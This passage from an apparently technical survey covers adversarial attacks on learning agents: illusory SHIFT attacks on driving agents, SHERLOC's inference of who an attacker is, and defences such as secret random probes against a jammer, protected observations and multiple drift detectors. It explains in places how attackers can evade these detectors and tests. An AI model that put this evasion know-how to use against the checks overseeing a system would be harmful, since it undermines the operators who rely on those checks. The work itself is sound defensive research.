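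SHIFT-I is consistent with everything the agent has already seen, but it moves so far from reality that one true image could expose it. SHIFT-O stays close to reality, but a pedestrian who suddenly vanishes doesn't fit the previous frames. Sun and colleagues describe this as a trilemma. They want an attack to change the meaning of a scene, fit the agent's earlier observations and stay close to the true scene. They found that every current method fails to meet at least one of these goals, though a future attack might do better.

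The adversary in these experiments sees the true scene at every moment, has the agent's policy, and knows its defences. Few real attackers would have all of this, so the scores show how badly the defences can fail, not how they would usually perform.

### Different attackers, the same attack

An operator who knows that an attack is under way may still be unable to tell who is behind it or what they want. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) describe an attacker by what it knows about the model under attack, which changes it can make to the inputs, and what it is trying to achieve. They try to infer all three from the attacks.

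Suppose a fraudster changes the income on a loan application but not the length of employment. The fraudster may believe the lender's model ignores employment, or may be unable to fake the employment records the lender checks. Both kinds of attacker would submit the same application.

Choi and colleagues study linear models, which add up weighted inputs. They prove that for any attack and any values of two of the attacker's three properties, some value of the third makes that attack the attacker's best choice. An observed attack is therefore consistent with a set of possible attackers, and knowing two of the properties isn't enough to identify which one is responsible.

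Their experiments score how well the inferred attackers reproduce the attacks and, separately, how well they match the true attacker's properties. A score of 0 is no better than the starting guess, and 1 is perfect. For linear models with eight inputs, the inferred attackers scored at least 0.95 for reproducing the attacks, but only 0.02 for matching the true attacker's knowledge, 0.20 for its objective and, even with extra information, 0.17 for its capability. On two real datasets, on energy use and breast cancer, the inferred attackers reproduced the attacks perfectly, but their properties were further from the truth than the starting guess.

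Attacks on models with curved responses reveal more about the attacker, because the best attack depends on the input and each new attack adds information. For quadratic models with 12 inputs, the scores for capability and objective both reached 1.00, but knowledge was still hard to recover, with a score of about 0.5.

Although the true attacker was not identified, defences based on the inferred attackers gave about 90% to 100% of the improvement that the defender would have gained by knowing it. An operator may therefore be able to respond well to an attack without knowing its source. The radio's imitation defence similarly worked well with an imperfect copy of the jammer.

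SHERLOC compares attackers only with one another. Its defender already knows that the changes are an attack, has the original inputs for comparison and knows the general form of the attacker. None of this is available to an operator who is still trying to tell an attack from a changed environment.

### Countermeasures and their limits

#### Secret and random probes

Starting a test at a random time prevents the adversary from going quiet beforehand, but the adversary can soon detect that the test has started. Suppose a jammer correctly predicts 90% of the radio's choices under the main policy but only 30% under the orthogonal policies. After the radio switches policies, each slot adds about 1.0 to the jammer's score for a change of policy, so the jammer would typically be 95% sure of the change within three slots.

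The operator can use those first few slots because, until the jammer notices the switch, it keeps blocking the channels that the main policy would have chosen. The orthogonal policies should therefore succeed much more often than the main policy did just before. After a change in the channel order, the main and orthogonal policies should all fail, and after a passing fault they should all succeed. Three slots are too few to judge by, but 50 short tests at random times would give 150 slots. If the jammer could recognise the switch from a single slot, the operator would have very little evidence to use.

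The policies also need to stay secret. An operator could train several pairs and use each one only a few times, so that an adversary who had watched earlier tests would not know the next pair. But every pair takes time to train, and a change in the channel order makes them all useless. If they were kept on the same device as the main policy, one theft would expose all the policies, including the main one.

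#### Measurements the adversary can't reach

Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting some of the agent's observations from tampering, which they call reality feedback. In one example, an agent navigates by two coloured landmarks, and the adversary can change where the landmarks appear to be but not where the walls appear to be. The agent could detect the attack by noticing that the distances between landmarks and walls had changed, and then navigate by the walls.

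In the pole task, they tested how much a protected observation helps. The highest possible score was 500.

| Protected observation | Agent without special training | Agent trained against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The pole | 9.8 | 182.4 |
| The cart | 8.8 | 15.5 |

Protecting the pole's readings did almost nothing for an agent that had never learned to rely on them. Protecting the cart's readings did little for either agent, because they contain less of the information needed to balance the pole. Even in the best case, the agent lost more than 60% of its score.

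An operator can use a protected measurement for diagnosis as well as control. If an independent camera shows a pedestrian and the agent's own camera doesn't, one of them is wrong. The disagreement locates the problem, but a broken camera could also cause it. Independent measurements of outcomes may also come too late, since rewards in many tasks are rare or delayed. A delivery company might learn that a route was bad only when the parcel arrived.

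#### Probes that fail for different reasons

Several probes help most when they rest on different assumptions. Broad interference defeats the orthogonal policies but is obvious in measurements of signal strength. A jammer with a stolen copy of the policies can use little power, but it still has to respond to the radio's choices. The operator might detect this by choosing channels at random for a while. An adversary trying to avoid every test has to meet several demands that may conflict.

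There is some evidence that what helps an attacker evade one check can hurt it against another. Each of the two versions of SHIFT is vulnerable to a different check. In the malware simulations by Yang, Lie and Papernot, very large changes could help an attacker against one drift detector but made the attacker less successful against another. Running both detectors would make it harder for the attacker to choose how large a change to make, although a moderate change might still get past both.

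Using more detectors means more false alarms. If two independent detectors each raise false alarms in 3% of normal cases, about 6% of normal cases will trigger at least one. Requiring both to agree would cut this to about 0.1%, but the adversary would then need to evade only one. The detectors also may not fail independently. If each misses 20% of attacks, both would miss 4% if their errors were unrelated, but up to 20% if the same trick defeated both.

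#### Testing against an adversary that knows the test

A detector's results against old attacks may be a poor guide to how it will do against an adversary that has studied it. The defences that Sun and colleagues tested had worked well against attacks that added small amounts of noise to each image, but they did much worse against an attack designed to get around them. This kind of evaluation is called adaptive because the attacker adapts to the defence before the test.

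An adaptive evaluation of the radio test would give the jammer copies of the orthogonal policies and tell it how the operator makes a diagnosis. The jammer could try broad interference, silence, or any tactic it learned in training. The operator would then measure both how often the diagnosis was wrong and how many transmissions were lost, because a jammer could block fewer transmissions now to make the operator retrain by mistake later.

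Franzmeyer and colleagues scored each attack by multiplying its damage by the probability that it would escape detection. An attack that did 100 units of damage but had a 97% chance of detection would score 3, while one that did 60 units and had a 5% chance of detection would score 57. By this measure, their learned illusory attacks were the most harmful on average. The score assumes that detection makes an attack worthless, which is true only if the operator has an effective response.

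A good result in such an evaluation applies only to the adversaries that took part. A learned attacker may fail because the test is sound or because the attacker's training went badly, and the operator cannot tell which from the result alone. Repeating the evaluation with several attackers and training methods would make bad training a less likely explanation. The operator would also have to repeat it after changing the test, since a new cutoff or a new pair of policies gives the adversary a different problem.
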